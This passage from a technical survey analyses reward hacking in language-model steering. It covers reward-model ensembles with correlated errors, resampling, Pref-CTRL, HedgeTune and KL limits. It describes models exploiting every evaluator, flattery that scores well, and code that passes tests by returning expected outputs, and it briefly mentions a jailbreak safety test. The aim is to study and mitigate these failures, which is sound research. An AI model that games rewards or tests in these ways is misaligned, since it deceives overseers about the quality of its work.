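Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved in 2026 that ensembles of reward models can bring the steered model's true quality to the level it would have with a perfect reward model. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n reward models, so quadrupling the ensemble halves it. The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one training process, that the scores are bounded, and that the process gives every response the right score on average. A bias that every training run learns violates the last assumption, and the paper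 leaves such bias to future work.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If each model's errors have a variance of s² and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors reduces the typical error to 45% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 77%, and adding more models can't reduce it below 71%.

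*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that adding correlated judges increases the number of votes more than the amount of information. It also cites a result that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, if three evaluators each fail on 10% of responses and each pair fails together on 5%, all three could fail together on 5% of responses or on none.

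*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on rewards from several models that judged its solutions. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The language model had apparently learned strategies that earned high rewards from all the evaluators.

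These experiments used best-of-K or reinforcement learning, but ensembles suit value functions well because they add computation only during scoring. Scoring 100,000 responses with five reward models takes 500,000 calls instead of 100,000, but requires no more generated text and no more work during steering. Averaging the scores before training also gives the same result as averaging five perfectly fitted value functions, because the expected value is linear in the scores.

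Averaging the scores of several reward models can also remove errors that affect every continuation of a prefix, provided that the models don't all make them. A value function can't remove these errors by averaging over continuations, which only removes errors that are unrelated to the prefix.

### Changing the training data

#### Sampling again from the steered model

Q♯ and MAVIS collect new training data under steering, to cover prefixes that the base model rarely writes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, use a simpler procedure:

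1. Sample four responses per prompt from the base model and score them with the reward model.
2. Train the value function with the final scores as targets.
3. Steer the base model with this value function, sample new responses, score them with the same reward model and train again.

Suppose the value function predicts 3.0 for a flattering prefix whose continuations score 2.0 on average but have a true quality of 1.0. New continuations would also score about 2.0, so training on them would lower the prediction to about 2.0. The prediction would not fall to 1.0, because the scores still include the reward model's error. Sampling new continuations therefore reduces the value function's overestimation of the score but does not reduce reward hacking.

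In this procedure, the steered model also writes the endings, so the value function's predictions shift from the score the base model would get towards the score the steered model would get.

The table shows the average reward on summaries and dialogue. All the methods selected blocks with beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step instead of one.

| Scorer | Summaries | Dialogue |
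|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Value function trained on final scores | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Four responses per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Four responses per prompt, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round added 0.3 points on dialogue but only 0.05 on summaries. A third round raised the dialogue reward only slightly, to 3.15.

Results at different steering strengths suggest that the extra data from sampling again reduced overestimation. With token reweighting on summaries, the reward-model scores of the two older value functions fell once the KL divergence passed 0.4, which is a sign of overestimation. The new value function reached a score of about 3.5 at a KL divergence of 0.8, while the older two stayed below 3.2.

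There is less evidence about true quality. GPT-4 preferred the two-round method's dialogue responses to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling and 72.5% for DPO. But Liu, Li and colleagues didn't report a GPT-4 win rate for a single round, so the comparison doesn't show how much the second round contributed. They also estimate that their method used eight times as much training computation as Value Augmented Sampling, so some of the gain may come from more data.

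The model used in the first round may matter too. In a test on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Liu, Li and colleagues trained one value function on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on responses from an uncensored version. Steering with the first value function raised the uncensored model's share of safe responses from 65% to 81%, and steering with the second raised it to 86%. They suggest that the uncensored model's more varied responses made better training data. The test used only 200 prompts, so the five-point difference could be due to chance.

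Sampling again also can't add responses that the base model would practically never write, since steering only chooses among the base model's likelier tokens.

#### Adding human preference pairs

*Pref-CTRL* adds information from outside the reward model. It trains RE-Control's value function on human preference pairs as well as scored responses. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}}-\log\sigma\big(V(s^{+})-V(s^{-})\big)+\big(V(s)-V(s^{+})\big)^2$$

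Here s⁺ is the base model's hidden state at the end of the response the annotator preferred, s⁻ is the state at the end of the rejected response, and s is the state at the end of the base model's own response. The regression loss is the same as in RE-Control. The second term, the margin loss, has the same form as a reward model's training loss and pushes the preferred response's value above the rejected one's. The last term, the regularizer, keeps the value of the base model's response close to that of the preferred response.

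The human pairs can correct the reward model where the two disagree. If annotators regularly rejected flattering responses that the reward model scored highly, the margin loss would lower the predicted value of flattery. But the pairs add little new information if the reward model was trained on them. The margin loss also applies only at the end of a response, so it affects earlier prefixes only indirectly.

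The regularizer is harder to justify, because it pulls the predicted values of the base model's response and the preferred response together even when the base model's response really is worse. The resulting value function's predictions are a compromise between the scores, the preferences and the regularizer, so they no longer estimate the expected score alone.

The table compares RE-Control (left of each arrow) with *Pref-CTRL* (right). The percentages show how often each judge preferred the steered response to the one people had preferred in the dataset. The last column gives the average score from UltraRM, the reward model used in training.

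| Base model and dataset | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled) | GPT-5.1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 66.8% → 73.5% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 53.5% → 53.7% | −2.65 → −2.45 |
| Hermes-3-8B, SHP | 79.8% → 80.4% | 74.8% → 76.4% | 60.9% → 61.4% | −2.30 → −2.17 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 81.9% → 82.9% | 85.4% → 85.6% | 73.3% → 74.6% | −5.41 → −5.29 |
| Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 85.5% → 85.7% | 84.0% → 84.3% | 73.1% → 73.6% | −4.32 → −4.27 |

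Every figure improved, but most gains were small. The largest gain was 6.7 points with the Llama judge, but the same comparison showed a gain of only 0.2 points with GPT-5.1 as the judge. On 1,000 prompts, 0.2 points is two responses, which is too few to support the paper's claim of statistical significance. On prompts from datasets not used in training, win rates were about two points higher than with RE-Control.

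The margin loss alone also seems to have caused mild reward hacking. With Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, it raised the average reward from −5.41 to −5.36, but the win rates from all three judges fell by 0.9 to 2.9 points. *Pref-CTRL* suggests that the margin loss can cause overoptimization and that the regularizer prevents it. The paper reports the regularizer alone in only one setting, Vicuna-7B on SHP, where it lowered the reward and two of the three win rates, so any benefit depends on combining the two terms.

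### Limiting the optimization

#### Choosing the strength of selection

If true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, developers can try to stop at the peak. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, calculates where this peak is for best-of-K and two related methods. It needs a set of responses with both a reward-model score and a true-quality score. It converts each reward-model score to its percentile u among the base model's responses, estimates the true quality q(u) at each percentile, and finds the K that solves

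$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+K\log u)\,u^{K-1}\,du=0$$

The left side is the rate at which average true quality changes as K increases. With K = 10, the factor 1 + K log u is positive above about the 90th percentile and negative below it, so a slightly larger K moves probability into the top tenth of responses. At the solution, this shift no longer raises average true quality.

In the earlier example where the top 1% of responses were worthless, the solution is K = 9.5, which matches the peak found there.

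HedgeTune can also adjust soft best-of-K, which samples K responses and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to exp(λr). The choice is nearly random when λ is small and almost matches ordinary best-of-K when λ is large. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward model wrong only for the top 5% of its scores. Once K reached about 50, soft best-of-K with the best λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-K.

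With trained reward models, tuning λ reached the peak in runs where true quality rose and then fell. In runs where selection only reduced quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no steering. Tuning can therefore reveal that a reward model is unsuitable, but it can't improve the reward model's ranking.

The main requirement is a measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, or a stronger reward model that would take too much compute to run on every response. If the judge shares the original reward model's biases, the calculated peak will be too high. Rare exploits are also hard to detect. If one response in a thousand is an exploit, a calibration set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none.

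Khalaf and colleagues tested selection between whole responses, not steering with a value function. Developers can choose K for best-of-K using only the base model's responses, because a larger K only changes how often each one is chosen. Steering at every token or block can produce responses that don't appear in a sample from the base model, so developers would have to generate responses at several steering strengths and have people rate them. With 300 prompts and five strengths, this takes 1,500 ratings. Each win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop in quality but too large to locate precisely the strength at which quality peaks.

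#### Limits on KL divergence and step size

A limit on KL divergence restricts how much the model's output can change overall, even if the reward model's errors are unknown. How well this protects against an exploit depends on how common the exploit already is. The table shows the smallest KL divergence at which an exploit could make up half of all responses.

| Exploit's share of the base model's responses | KL divergence needed to reach 50% |
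|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.9 |

A limit of 1 would rule out the last two cases but not the first. The limit also restricts improvements, because making a rare but excellent kind of response common requires just as much KL divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a KL penalty doesn't directly address the reward model's errors, and that a large change is desirable when the improvement is certain. They found that ensembles and KL penalties complement each other, and that ensembles achieve a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

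Methods that edit hidden states usually limit the size and number of their steps. With Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF, *Pref-CTRL* achieved its highest reward with a step size of 0.5 and 100 updates. Larger values of either lowered the reward, though it changed little near the peak. Choosing these settings by the reward-model score can prevent overestimation by the value function, because the score falls when the value function's predictions fail, but it can't prevent reward hacking, since the score keeps rising when the reward model itself is being exploited.

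### Replacing the reward model with checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check the final answer and score it 1 or 0, so developers don't need a learned reward model.

Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, labels each step of a maths solution by having a language model complete the solution several times from that step and checking the final answers with a program. The label is either the share of correct completions or, in a simpler version, 1 if any completion is correct and 0 otherwise. VinePPO, a 2024 variant of PPO, also samples completions from intermediate steps but uses their average result in place of the critic's prediction. This avoids the critic's fitting error but requires new completions throughout training.

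With a reliable checker, most of the remaining error is sampling noise and fitting error, and more data can reduce both. For a step with a 50% chance of success, the estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points with eight completions and 9 with 32.

The 2025 experiments by Yuan and colleagues on AIME and by Zhou and colleagues on GSM8K used this kind of reward, so their gains in accuracy can't come from a reward model's stylistic biases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, however, models judged the maths solutions, and reward and accuracy eventually diverged.

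A checker still gives full marks to a solution with faulty reasoning if the final answer is right, and this is most common when answers are easy to guess. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and a prefix leads only to random guesses, so the prefix's true value is 25%. If eight completions are sampled and one correct answer is enough for a label of 1, the prefix gets that label 90% of the time. Using the share of correct completions as the label avoids this exaggeration but still counts lucky guesses.

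Tests for code also check only particular cases, so a program can pass by returning the expected outputs without solving the general problem. Optimization will favour such programs if the base model writes them. Even with a perfect checker, the value function can overestimate, because it has to predict the result before the response is finished. On very hard problems, the labels may also contain almost no information. If a prefix leads to a correct answer 1% of the time, eight completions sampled from it will all fail in 92% of cases.

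Checkable labels suit maths problems with known answers, formal proofs, code with thorough tests, and tool use where a program can check whether the task succeeded. They can also cover parts of other tasks, such as a word limit or a required format. For the business plan, a program could check the sums in a cost forecast, but judging whether the answer is honest or flattering would still require a human or a model trained to imitate human judgement.
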